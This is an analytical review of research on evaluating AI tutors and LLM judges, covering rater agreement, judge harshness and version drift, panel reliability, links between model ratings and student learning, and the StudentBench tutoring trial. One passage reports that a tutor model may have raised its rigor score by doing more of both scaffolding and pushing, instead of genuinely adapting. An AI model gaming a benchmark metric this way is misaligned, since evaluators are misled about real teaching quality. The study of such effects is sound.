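| Maurya and colleagues, pilot | All eight MRBench dimensions | 8 conversations, 4 raters | Fleiss' kappa | 0.65 |
| Kochmar and colleagues | Four MRBench dimensions | 83 replies, 6 raters | Fleiss' kappa | 0.64 |
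| Srinivasa and colleagues | Problem-specific criteria | 2,475 criteria, 3 ratings each | Not named | 0.75 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether a moment called for scaffolding | About 3.5 teachers per moment | Unanimous moments | 68% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether a moment called for rigor | About 3.5 teachers per moment | Unanimous moments | 63% |

These numbers are not directly comparable. Kappa subtracts the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

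kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is for two raters and Fleiss' kappa is for more. If the 0.75 from Srinivasa and colleagues is simple percent agreement and about half of the criteria pass, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is also 0.50, well below the 0.71 for MRBench. Unanimity is a harder test than agreement between pairs. If exactly three teachers had judged each moment and 68% of the votes were unanimous, any two teachers would have agreed about 79% of the time, since one pair in three still agrees when the vote is split.

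Neither MRBench figure is broken down by the eight dimensions, and the 0.64 also combines several dimensions. An average of 0.71 could come from near-perfect agreement on whether a reply reveals the answer and poor agreement on whether the guidance is adequate. In the MET project, reliability was much lower for questioning than for managing behavior. Agreement on tutoring rubrics probably also varies by dimension.

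Several of the same projects measured how well automatic scoring matched people.

| Source | What the software judged | Sample | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kochmar and colleagues | Recognizing the mistake | 1,547 replies | Macro F1, best team | 0.72 |
| Kochmar and colleagues | Locating the mistake | 1,547 replies | Macro F1, best team | 0.60 |
| Kochmar and colleagues | Providing guidance | 1,547 replies | Macro F1, best team | 0.58 |
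| Srinivasa and colleagues | Problem-specific criteria | 2,475 criteria | Not named | 0.78 |
| Yang and colleagues | Quality of a reply | 100 problems | Pearson correlation | 0.89 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether the tutor scaffolded | Held-out transcripts | F1 | 0.93 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether the tutor pushed for rigor | Held-out transcripts | F1 | 0.64 |

The F1 score combines how often the software is right when it uses a label with the share of that label's true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages the score over all the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

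In the study by Srinivasa and colleagues, a model judge agreed with human raters at 0.78, while people agreed with one another at only 0.75, which suggests that the judge can replace a human rater. In Michael Kane's terms, this supports the scoring inference, because the judge decides whether a reply meets a written criterion about as experts do. It doesn't support generalization, because everyone rated the same replies and the study didn't test whether the tutor would do as well in other conversations. It also doesn't support extrapolation, because no student learned from these replies.

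The support for scoring is also limited because all the raters worked from the same criteria, and another expert might have started from a different ideal reply. Two experts could test this by independently writing criteria for the same samples and checking whether the tutors rank in the same order. The judge's small lead over the human raters also doesn't show that it is more accurate. Each rater has quirks that lower their agreement with the others, so a judge that always gave the most typical answer would agree with each rater more often than the raters agree with one another, even if the judge and the raters all made the same mistakes.

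### What the BEA competition found

The figures from Kochmar and colleagues come from the 2025 competition at BEA, a workshop on language technology for education. The 2023 competition had asked teams to generate teachers' replies, and this one asked them to score replies automatically. More than 50 teams took part. They received 2,476 labeled replies to develop their systems and then had to predict the labels of 1,547 new ones.

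On recognizing mistakes, the best accuracy was 88%, only about 14 points above the roughly 74% that a program would get by always answering "yes". On locating mistakes, the best team reached 77%, compared with 58% for always answering "yes".

Most of the difficulty seems to come from the middle label, "to some extent". When the organizers merged it with "yes", the best macro F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.92 for recognizing mistakes and from 0.60 to 0.84 for locating them. Some improvement was inevitable, because two labels are easier to predict than three. But the two raters in the algebra example also disagreed over whether to choose "to some extent" or "yes", and no program can predict a label well if people apply it inconsistently.

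In another part of the competition, teams had to identify which of nine tutors, human or machine, had written each reply. The best team did so almost perfectly, with a macro F1 of 0.97. Tutors' styles are therefore recognizable even when their names are hidden, and a rater who likes a particular style could still favor the same tutor in every conversation.

### Narrow criteria or broad scales?

Yang and colleagues' results are the best argument for writing yes-or-no criteria for each problem. With these criteria, their judge's scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.89, compared with 0.45 for a judge without a rubric. They also had two judges score four tutors. On the four dimensions with problem-specific criteria, each tutor's average score differed between the judges by at most 0.06. On brevity, which had the same criterion for every problem, the difference was as large as 0.25.

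Narrow questions may also limit the halo effect. Maurya and colleagues told their raters to treat each dimension as independent, and the same model often scored well on one dimension and poorly on another. Llama 3.1 405B recognized 94% of mistakes but had an encouraging tone in only 16% of its replies. GPT-4 recognized as many mistakes but gave away the answer in nearly half of its replies. This counts against the prediction that raters will score separate criteria from one overall impression, at least for questions this specific.

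The main disadvantage of narrow criteria is that they reward matching what an expert had in mind, so a good but unexpected reply may get no credit. Some important qualities also depend on balance. For example, checking whether a tutor revealed the answer isn't enough to judge whether it gave too much help.

In *LearnLM*, Google's LearnLM Team (2024) used broad scales instead and applied them to whole conversations. The team wrote 49 scenarios, each specifying a subject, a goal and a type of learner, such as one who wants quick answers and never shows work. Experienced tutors played the learners. Each held one conversation with LearnLM, a version of Gemini trained for teaching, and one with another system, without knowing which was which. The conversations had to last at least ten turns.

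A separate pool of 228 experts (248 in another part of the paper) then read the transcripts, with about three experts assessing each pair of conversations. They rated each tutor on 29 statements, using a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and then compared the two tutors directly. Two of the statements are that the tutor doesn't give away answers too quickly and that it doesn't withhold information unproductively. The analysis allowed for differences between raters and between scenarios, so one harsh rater could not easily distort the comparison.

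The experts preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the ranking is only of historical interest. The design is still useful because it follows the main advice from the teacher research, which is to use several raters and many conversations. The paper doesn't report how closely the raters agreed. LearnLM also received the highest marks in every category and on almost all of the 29 statements, which may partly be a halo effect.

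The sensible choice for a developer probably depends on the question. Yes-or-no criteria suit questions a rater can settle by reading the reply, such as whether the mathematics is right or whether it states the answer. Deciding whether the help suited the student takes more judgment, so it makes sense to ask several experienced teachers and report how much they disagree.

### What single replies leave out

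A tutor that answers every message with a good question could get full marks for each reply and still exhaust a student who has asked for an explanation four times. Raters who see only one reply can't notice this. They also can't tell whether the tutor returns to an earlier misunderstanding or gradually withdraws its help.

Macina and colleagues found that lengthening the conversation before a reply can change the results. They measured how often their reward model scored a tutor model's reply above a human teacher's. In short conversations, LearnLM 1.5 Pro scored higher than the teacher 64% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 63%, so the two looked about equally good. In longer ones, LearnLM scored higher 66% of the time and Llama only 49%. Yang and colleagues also found that GPT-5 stayed within the current step less often as a conversation went on, doing so in 18% of its second replies but only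 9% of its third.

TutorMoments, which tries to capture more of the situation, contains 462 transcripts of remote one-on-one tutoring, almost all in mathematics, with students in grades 2 to 7. Teachers marked points where the tutor faced an important choice and described what the student needed. To test a language model, Zhang and colleagues give it the transcript up to one of these points and let it write three replies, with a simulated student answering in between. A model judge then checks whether the tutor scaffolded when the teachers thought the student needed support, or pushed for rigor when they thought the student was ready. Doing too much of the student's thinking counts as a failure in both cases.

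Zhang and colleagues criticize MRBench and MathTutorBench for rewarding tutors that withhold answers whatever the situation. That criticism seems fair, since the guiding algebra reply would be poor if the student had already tried x = 1, seen that the results differed and asked why. But teachers also disagreed when judging the situation, and were unanimous on only about two thirds of the moments.

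When given a simple instruction to tutor well, most of the models rarely challenged students who were ready for it. Claude Opus 4.8 challenged students appropriately in 21% of these moments, compared with 18% for the original human tutors, although the human tutors had done badly in many of the moments included. When the prompt explained the trade-off between scaffolding and rigor, Opus's rate rose to 83%.

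But Opus may not have become much better at adapting. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each tutor's mix of actions differed between the two kinds of moment, and for Opus that difference barely changed. Because a tutor can get credit for pushing for rigor even if it also scaffolds, Opus could have raised its score by doing more of both in both kinds of moment. This fits the prediction that scores will rise quickly once they become targets. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether students learn more from the higher-scoring tutors.

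The judge is also less dependable on rigor than on scaffolding. Opus 4.8, which also served as the judge, found only 55% of the pushes for rigor that teachers had described. Five turns are also a very small part of a session, since the original sessions averaged 54 minutes and 384 turns. The LearnLM conversations were longer, but people played the learners, and a person who already understands the material can't show whether the tutor taught it. The LearnLM Team acknowledged that it was unclear how well its ratings would translate into learning, and planned to start measuring learning outcomes directly.

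## Language models as raters of teaching

Most tutoring benchmarks use a language model as a judge, and usually justify trusting it by showing that its scores agree with people's. Researchers have recently checked model judges for faults that human observers can have even when their scores agree, such as harshness, halo effects and drift. One study also compared models' ratings of classroom lessons with how much the teachers' students learned.

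### Harsh judges and new versions

The most thorough audit, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), used student essays. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national high school exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 essays in English. Each model scored each essay three times. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting any scores (pre-registration), which makes it harder to pick out striking results afterwards.

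On the Brazilian essays, all 12 models' scores had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores. But on a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored essays 30 points above the human average, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below it. A developer who looked only at the correlations might think the models were interchangeable, because subtracting 189 points from every score doesn't change the correlation.

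Trained people differ much less than the models do. Two trained raters had scored each of the English essays, and their averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the highest and lowest of the models' averages differed by 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with just two people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of the models' averages was also 8 to 15 times that of the human raters' averages.

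As with human raters, harshness matters most when a score has to reach a fixed standard. Sunkavalli tried a pass mark of 600 on the Brazilian essays, and 56% of all the essays passed on their human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting Nova Lite's scores by its average error on 100 essays scored by people cut this to 10%, although another 16% of essays then passed despite having failed on their human scores.

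The wording of the prompt also affects how harshly a model rates. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the order of the models from lenient to harsh stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. This is a good reason to treat a judge and its prompt together as one rater.

A new version of a model can give very different scores from the old one. Sunkavalli tested five version changes, and all of them shifted the scores by more than chance would explain. The smallest shift was 19 points. Scores fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and rose by 125 points between Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite. If a developer switched to a new judge halfway through a project, a tutor that hadn't changed could seem to get much better or worse.

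This is a form of rater drift, but developers can deal with it more easily than school districts can. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, though the smallest needed about 100 essays. A developer can also have the new version rescore every old conversation, which would be far too much work for human observers. But a developer may not be able to go back to the old version. One provider cut off Sunkavalli's access to a model partway through the study.

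The evidence on halo effects is less clear. Sunkavalli's pre-registered comparison suggested that models let a general impression affect separate scores somewhat more than trained people do, but it compared models scoring Brazilian essays with people scoring English ones. When Sunkavalli had the models score the same English essays on the same traits as the people, no model showed a larger halo effect than the more susceptible of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. Having the judge score each criterion in a separate run roughly halved the halo effect in a test with six cheap models.

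### More runs or more judges?

Running a model again on the same essay usually produces a similar score. When only variation between runs counted as error, nine of Sunkavalli's 12 models reached a reliability of at least 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two runs. However, on three of the four sets of English essays, the best model's typical error was larger than the typical difference between the two trained raters.

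Sunkavalli also divided the variance in the Brazilian scores by source.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essay question | 3.5% |
| Essay | 56.7% |
| Judge's general harshness | 16.7% |
| Judge × question | 1.0% |
| Judge × essay | 14.3% |
| Repeated runs | 7.8% |

These shares imply that one run of one judge ranks essays on the same question with a reliability of 56.7 ÷ (56.7 + 14.3 + 7.8), or 0.72. Averaging three runs of that judge raises the reliability to 0.77, while averaging one run from each of three different judges raises it to 0.89. The two options cost about the same, but only the second averages out each judge's particular reactions to particular essays.

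*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) extends this kind of calculation to the wording of the prompt. Its example uses simulated ratings of 120 short English requests. Kishore chose the error sizes, so the figures illustrate the method and don't describe real models.

| Prompt wordings | Models | Runs of each | Ratings per response | Reliability for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
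| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |

Repeated runs of a single model and prompt agreed at about 0.93, but reliability across other reasonable prompts and models was 0.74. Someone who checked only repeated runs would therefore badly overestimate how well the scores hold up when the prompt or model changes.

Kishore also gave all the simulated models a preference for longer responses. The combined score from three models and four prompts still correlated at 0.88 with the average score from three human raters, well above the usual benchmark of 0.70. The bias became visible only when Kishore checked whether the gap between the model and human scores grew with response length.

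### When a reliability figure describes the answers

Some reliability statistics provide almost no information about the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten claims, similar to how TutorBench scores tutors. Zhu constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on each claim was known.

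Zhu then calculated KR-20, a common measure of how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts on the 180 answers with usable output and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. If KR-20 were used to measure the judge's reliability, a judge that made no errors would therefore get almost the same score.

This happens because using one judge with one prompt leaves no other scores to compare with the judge's, so its errors can't be separated from the differences between answers and between checklist items. In a simulation, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers varied in quality. As a result, KR-20 moved from 0.01 to 0.68.

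To learn about the judge itself, a developer needs correct verdicts for a sample of answers, or at least several prompts or judges to compare. With correct verdicts, Zhu could see that Haiku was too generous. It credited 10.4% of the claims missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so rewriting those five might remove many of the errors.

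Tutoring rubrics are harder to check this way because people often disagree about the correct verdict, as they might about the guiding reply in the algebra example. When experienced teachers disagree, a judge's "error rate" depends partly on which teachers supplied the reference verdicts.

### What a panel of judges is worth

If one judge is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to average several. This works well when their errors are unrelated, but language models learn from similar text and may make similar mistakes. Suppose that each judge's error has variance V, and that any two judges' errors correlate at r. The error variance of the average of n judges is then:

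error variance of the panel = V × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

With unrelated errors, r is 0 and the formula gives V ÷ n, as in the Spearman-Brown calculation. Dividing V by the panel's error variance gives the number of independent judges that would be equally accurate:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8, independent judges. The effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, no matter how many judges a developer adds.

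| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | No limit |
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Together, one model and one equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated give slightly more accurate ratings than nine models whose errors correlate at 0.5, so adding a different kind of rater may help more than adding another model.

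Shared errors also weaken the earlier estimate, based on Hillsborough's principals, that four judges instead of one could raise the limit on reliability from 0.67 to 0.89. If the judges' biases correlated at 0.5, four judges would be equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones, and real differences between tutors could account for at most 51 ÷ (51 + 25/1.6), or 77%, of the variance. An ordinary reliability study would not reveal this problem, because it would count the judges' shared bias as a difference between tutors.

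A rough estimate from Sunkavalli's data suggests that a panel of models may add little. A typical model's average over three runs correlated at about 0.52 with the human scores on the Brazilian essays. If the errors peculiar to each model are unrelated to the human scores, averaging an unlimited number of such models would raise the correlation to only about 0.59 (0.52 ÷ √0.77). Noise in the human scores must account for some of the gap between 0.59 and a perfect correlation, and errors that the models share may account for the rest.

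### Model ratings and student learning

Essay scores given by people are still ratings. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) went further by comparing models' ratings of teaching with value-added scores. It used transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons that the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness (NCTE) recorded in four American school districts between 2010 and 2013. Trained experts had already rated videos of the same lessons using the Mathematical Quality of Instruction and CLASS.

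Hardy and Kim gave 16 language models segments of these transcripts and asked them to rate seven aspects of teaching. Four came from the mathematics rubric: the teacher's explanations, how well the teacher dealt with students' errors, imprecise language, and students' mathematical reasoning. The other three, from CLASS, were behavior management, instructional dialogue, and classroom climate. Hardy and Kim tested each model with three prompts from an earlier study. One only described the criterion, another asked the model to reason step by step, and the third added detail from the rubric.

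To compare the ratings with learning, they used Kendall's tau, a correlation based only on the order of the scores. Take any two lessons. If the model rates lesson A above lesson B, and A's teacher also has the higher value-added score, the pair counts as a match. If the orders differ, it counts as a mismatch. When there are no ties:

tau = (matching pairs − mismatched pairs) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means the two orders are identical, 0 means they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. With a tau of 0.10, they agree on 55% of pairs. This measure suits a study of model judges because a judge's harshness doesn't affect it. To allow for noise in the value-added scores, Hardy and Kim enlarged the correlations with learning, so those figures don't convert directly into percentages of pairs.

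The models agreed with one another more than with the experts, even though they came from different developers. Each model's scores for different aspects of teaching were also more strongly correlated than the experts' scores were. Hardy and Kim suggest that the models apply the same general standard of good teaching to whatever the prompt asks about. They think this standard comes from training on similar internet text, which contains hardly any real elementary school lessons. The result supports the prediction that models will score separate criteria from one overall impression, although Sunkavalli's essay scores did not show that models are worse than people at keeping criteria separate.

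Hardy and Kim's main analysis of learning covered four of the seven criteria: behavior management, instructional dialogue, imprecise language and dealing with errors. The models' ratings often correlated negatively with value-added scores, meaning that lessons tended to be rated higher when the teacher's students learned less. Models that agreed more with the experts were no better at identifying effective teachers, and many were worse. Models trained to reason at length did no better than ordinary versions, and the prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning did not improve results either.

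Scores from some smaller or older models correlated slightly better with learning, even though they agreed less with the experts' scores. In the examples Hardy and Kim looked at, these scores often seemed to be based on superficial features of the transcript that happened to go with larger learning gains, rather than on the rubric. A good correlation with learning therefore isn't enough reason to trust a rubric score if nobody knows what produced it.

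They then combined models in two ways. One gave more weight to models that did well on a test of knowledge about teaching, and the other used only transcripts that three models rated identically. Neither improved the correlation with learning, and both often made it worse. For dealing with students' errors, the typical tau was about −0.15 for individual models and −0.28 for the weighted combinations.

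Averaging can explain this worsening because it reduces the errors peculiar to each model and leaves what the models have in common. If the common part is negatively related to learning, reducing those errors makes the negative relationship stronger, just as it would strengthen a positive one. The results for unanimous ratings are harder to interpret because they cover only the transcripts on which the models agreed.

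### Are the models making the same mistakes?

Hardy and Kim also used a generalizability study to find out where the mismatch between the model ratings and learning came from. For each rating, they put the model's score and the teacher's value-added score on a similar scale and squared the difference. They then estimated how much of the variation in these squared differences came from each source.

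| Source of variation in the mismatch | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 7% |
| Prompt | 2% |
| Criterion | 8% |
| Transcript | 2% |
| Criterion × transcript | 4% |
| Model × criterion × transcript | 19% |
| Model × prompt × transcript | 14% |
| Other combinations | 11% |
| Residual | 24% |

The small shares for model and prompt mean that no model or prompt was reliably much better than the others, so switching to another one from the study would probably not solve the problem. A kind of prompt that nobody tried could still be much better.

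The table is weaker evidence that all the models make the same mistakes. The largest shares of the variation come from combinations that involve a particular model and a particular transcript, so different models may misjudge different lessons. Only 4% of the variation was specific to a criterion and transcript but common to all models and prompts. This share rose to 12% when Hardy and Kim took into account whether each rating was too high or too low.

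Their figures for the direction of the errors allow a rough estimate of r for the panel formula. For one criterion, two models with the same prompt shared about a quarter of the variation in their errors from transcript to transcript. With r = 0.25, nine models would be equivalent to three independent judges, and all 16 to 3.4. Even this r may be too high, because every model's error includes the same noise in the value-added scores. The models' errors clearly overlap, but the variance shares alone don't show that most of the error is shared.

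About 59% of the variation in the experts' mismatches with learning depended on the criterion or on the combination of criterion and lesson segment, compared with about 15% for the models. Differences in the experts' general harshness explained none of the variation in their mismatches. Some criteria may have less to do with test gains than others, and a school could respond by choosing different criteria. Errors that depend on a particular model reading a particular transcript are much harder to predict or correct.

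### How much weight can the negative result bear?

A value-added score summarizes a whole year, while the models saw only a short part of one lesson. Even an excellent rater's scores would correlate weakly with value-added given so little to watch. In the MET project, a single CLASS observation had a reliability of 0.31, and error-free CLASS scores would have correlated with underlying value-added at about 0.37. A person who rated one lesson could therefore expect a correlation of about 0.37 × √0.31, or 0.21, after adjusting for noise in value-added. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to a tau of about 0.13.

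The experts in Hardy and Kim's study did about as well as this calculation suggests. Their tau was 0.14 and 0.06 on the two CLASS criteria and 0.11 and 0.03 on the two criteria from the mathematics rubric. These relationships were consistently positive in most of Hardy and Kim's statistical checks, but they are weak, so the experts' performance is a low baseline to beat.

The low ceiling can explain why a model's correlation is close to zero, but not why it is clearly negative, because random noise weakens a correlation without reversing it. Either the models give higher ratings to teaching with some feature that is associated with smaller gains, or the negative correlation is due to chance in the sample.

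The result could well be due to chance. Hardy and Kim collected about 103,000 ratings, but dividing these among 16 models, three prompts and seven criteria leaves only about 300 transcript segments per criterion. If the segments were independent, tau would have a margin of error of about ±0.08 before the adjustment for noise. Segments from the same teacher in the same year share a value-added score, so the real margin is wider. Similar results from 16 models do little to rule out chance, because the models all rated the same segments and any accident of the sample would affect all of them. The size of the effect is also a little suspicious, since −0.28 is twice as far from zero as the experts' best result.

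In another analysis, Hardy and Kim adjusted the value-added scores for the school, the class and several other influences. The models' average correlation with learning was then negative on all seven criteria, ranging from −0.12 for students' reasoning to −0.36 for behavior management. Differences between districts or in the makeup of classes are therefore less likely to explain the result. But the analysis also adjusted for teachers' mathematical knowledge, which a good rater might notice in a lesson, so the adjustment could remove part of the relationship under study.

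Reading transcripts may also have misled the models, whereas the experts could watch the video. A transcript contains more talk about behavior when a teacher constantly praises and corrects students than when the class is orderly. If models treat this talk as active management, they could rank teachers in the wrong order, which might explain why behavior management had the most negative correlation.

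A kindergarten study partly supports this explanation. In *I Code or AI Code*, Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 apply CLASS to transcripts of 87 observations in Hong Kong. GPT-5 agreed with human raters more closely on emotional support and the quality of feedback than on classroom organization, where a rater needs to see what children are doing. But agreement was also weaker on instructional support as a whole, where Fong and colleagues had expected the model to do best because so much of it consists of talk. They had selected recordings with clear sound, mostly with one teacher in the room, so agreement may be worse in ordinary classrooms.

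The models in Hardy and Kim's study had less preparation than the human experts, who had passed a certification test and regularly checked their scoring against a common standard. The models received a short prompt. Several of them, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, are no longer current. Newer models might do better if given the full rubric and scored examples, but this is a guess until somebody checks their ratings against learning. Reasoning models did no better than the others, which suggests that greater general ability won't be enough.

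Repeating the study on other lessons would be the best test. According to Hardy and Kim, only the NCTE and MET data combine classroom recordings, expert ratings and value-added scores on a large scale, and the MET data are not public. For now, their study is good evidence that a model's ratings can agree with experts' without being related to how much students learn, but much weaker evidence that model judges generally prefer worse teaching.

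### Counting what teachers do

Another study of the same classrooms had more encouraging results. *The NCTE Transcripts* (Demszky and Hill, 2022) used a model to count specific things that teachers and students said, instead of asking it how good the lesson was. Experts labeled about 2,300 exchanges between students and teachers and another 2,000 student remarks. Demszky and Hill used these labels to train RoBERTa, a small language model, to recognize the same things in all 1,660 transcripts.

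Three of Demszky and Hill's measures concern how much students take part in the mathematics. "Uptake" means the teacher builds on something a student said. A focusing question asks students to explain their thinking, such as "How come you can't put it there?" The third measure counts remarks in which students give mathematical reasons. Demszky and Hill averaged each count over a teacher's lessons in a year and compared the average with the teacher's value-added score for that year, adjusting for the characteristics of the teacher and class.

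| Measure | Classifier accuracy (F1) | Change in value-added per extra instance in 7.5 minutes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake of student ideas | 0.69 | 0.12 SD | 0.05 |
| Focusing questions | 0.50 | 0.23 SD | 0.10 |
| Student reasoning | 0.65 | 0.19 SD | 0.09 |

All three relationships are positive and statistically significant, even though the classifier made many mistakes. The experts disagreed with more than half of its "focusing question" labels. Students' share of the talk had no clear relationship with value-added, so what students say seems to matter more than how much they say. All three measures also correlated positively with expert ratings.

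However, the evidence is not especially strong. Each of the three estimates is only a little more than twice its standard error, and none would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the seven measures Demszky and Hill tested against value-added. They also warn that the relationship may not be causal, since a better mathematical task could produce both richer discussion and more learning. An earlier study of 27 teachers by Hill and colleagues found no clear relationship between value-added and the use of students' ideas.

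The difference between counting and judging may not explain the two studies' results, because the studies also differ in other ways. Demszky and Hill averaged over whole lessons, which makes any real relationship easier to detect, while Hardy and Kim compared single segments with a yearly score. RoBERTa was also trained on thousands of expert labels, whereas Hardy and Kim's 16 models received only instructions. A fairer comparison would have a current model count the same three things in the same lessons, rate those lessons on a rubric, and average both results for each teacher.

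Hardy and Kim included some smaller models from Hardy's earlier work as a comparison and to check that the task was possible from transcripts alone. These models are encoders, like RoBERTa, which give a text a score or label and don't write replies. Hardy and Kim show the results only on a chart, so the size of any advantage over the large models is hard to judge.

A developer could count similar things in tutoring conversations, such as how often the tutor builds on the student's own equation. But a relationship found among teachers who weren't trying to raise the count might disappear once a developer trained a tutor to raise it.

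### From classrooms to chatbots

Hardy and Kim's models rated people teaching whole classes, so their results may not apply to one-on-one conversations with a chatbot. A tutoring transcript covers a complete exchange and contains everything the tutor and student wrote to each other, so missing video is not a problem. Model judges might therefore be better at rating chatbot tutors than classroom teachers, as long as they use the right criteria.

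In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee and Park (2026) developed a five-level scale for how directly a reply helps the student with the task and checked it against human ratings. They then applied it to 14,637 language model replies to 203 students in a university course on AI. The level of help was related to what students did next in the conversation, but it added little to predictions of their results on three later exams once Lee and Park accounted for the students' earlier achievement and their behavior in the conversations.

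This fits the prediction that ratings of tutoring will be only weakly related to learning, but the study could easily have missed a real effect. More than 95% of the replies either explained something or solved the problem, so there was very little guiding to compare with telling. Students' questions also influenced the help they received. A struggling student may have requested more solutions and then done worse on the exam for other reasons. Lee and Park also adjusted for behavior in the conversation, which may have removed part of the tutor's effect if hints help students by getting them to do more of the work themselves.

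## Tutors compared by what learners can do afterwards

Assigning students to tutors at random avoids the problem in Lee and Park's study, where struggling students may have asked for more help. If the students then take a test without help, a difference between the groups' average scores is good evidence that one tutor taught more than another.

Few studies of language-model tutors compare them by what learners can do afterwards. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, sorted 88 studies by the strongest claim about learners each supports.

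| Strongest evidence in the study | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| A reply or a component of the tutor works as intended | 12 |
| The teaching is of good quality | 49 |
| Learners do better during the task or conversation | 17 |
| Real learners make learning gains | 9 |
| Learning transfers to new material or lasts | 1 |

Of the 88 studies, 10 measured human learning and one measured transfer or delayed retention. Adak and colleagues warn that these are not failure rates, since many of the studies only set out to build tools such as a judge or a simulated student. But even among the 62 studies whose tutor followed an explicit teaching strategy, only 10 measured learning.

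Experiments on AI in education are becoming more common. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found strong causal evidence in 20 of more than 800 papers. Stanford SCALE's November update (2026) counts 52 such papers, including some on tools for teachers.

### What an hour of tutoring added

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) measured both how well a set of AI tutors taught and how much students learned from them, which makes it an unusually direct test of whether better teaching goes with more learning. Handshake AI, part of a career platform for students, funded the work and recruited 2,383 adults, mostly aged 18 to 24, paying them $50 a session.

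Each participant took a 27-question test of quantitative or verbal reasoning modeled on the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. They spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes and one hour in their assigned group, then took a second test with new questions on the same concepts. About half took the two tests in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty wouldn't be mistaken for learning.

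Some participants worked with one of 13 AI tutors by text chat, and others had a human tutor on a video call. A control group watched educational videos unrelated to the GRE. Both kinds of tutor could see a student's mistakes on the first test but not the questions on the second. All the AI tutors received the same short prompts for each subject and had to plan the lesson, write practice problems and teach.

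After adjustment for scores on the first test, students with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21). Students with human tutors gained 7.04 points more (3.88 to 10.20). An advantage of 6.15 points equals about 1.7 more correct answers out of 27.

The control group improved by 7.8 points, presumably because its members had reviewed their mistakes and knew the format. Without this group, the AI tutors would have appeared to produce a gain of about 14 points, more than twice the 6.15-point difference between the groups. Even that difference may overstate the effect of the conversations, because nobody in the control group spent the hour on GRE practice problems, and some of the benefit might come from the practice alone.

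### Are AI and human tutors really equivalent?

Northcutt and colleagues conclude that AI tutoring is statistically equivalent to expert human tutoring. In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would still treat as negligible, and check whether the whole confidence interval lies within it. The margin in this study was 4.09 points, a quarter of a standard deviation of learning gains. Students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, and the 90% confidence interval (−2.18 to 1.03) lay within the margin (p = .015).

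This margin is generous. Human tutoring added 7.04 points, so a tutor could provide less than half of that benefit and still count as equivalent. The interval rules out such a large loss for the AI tutors as a group, but not for each of them. Gemma 4 31B, a small Google model, passed its own equivalence test with an interval from −3.93 to 1.75, so the data don't rule out that it provides less than half the benefit of human tutoring. Northcutt and colleagues emphasize that it cost 918 times less than a human tutor for each point gained, at about $0.07 a session compared with $75.

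The p-value is also less reliable than it looks. Only nine human tutors taught each subject, and sessions that share a tutor or a student aren't independent. Shared tutors and students link 102 of the 140 human sessions into a single group, so the test has only 1.59 degrees of freedom, which leaves very little independent information for estimating the margin of error. The reported interval implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, whereas treating every session as independent would give about 1.3.

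With the larger standard error, the interval would run from about −2.7 to 1.6, still within the margin. Equivalence also held when Northcutt and colleagues excluded students who took part in both subjects. The combined result is therefore plausible, but the results for each subject are weaker. In verbal reasoning, students with AI tutors gained 2.19 points less, and the interval extended to −4.31, so the test did not establish equivalence. In quantitative reasoning, the conclusion depended on the choice of statistical model.

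In five of the seven topics tested, the best AI tutor had a higher average gain than the human tutors. This comparison favors the AI tutors, because the highest of 13 averages is usually high partly by luck.

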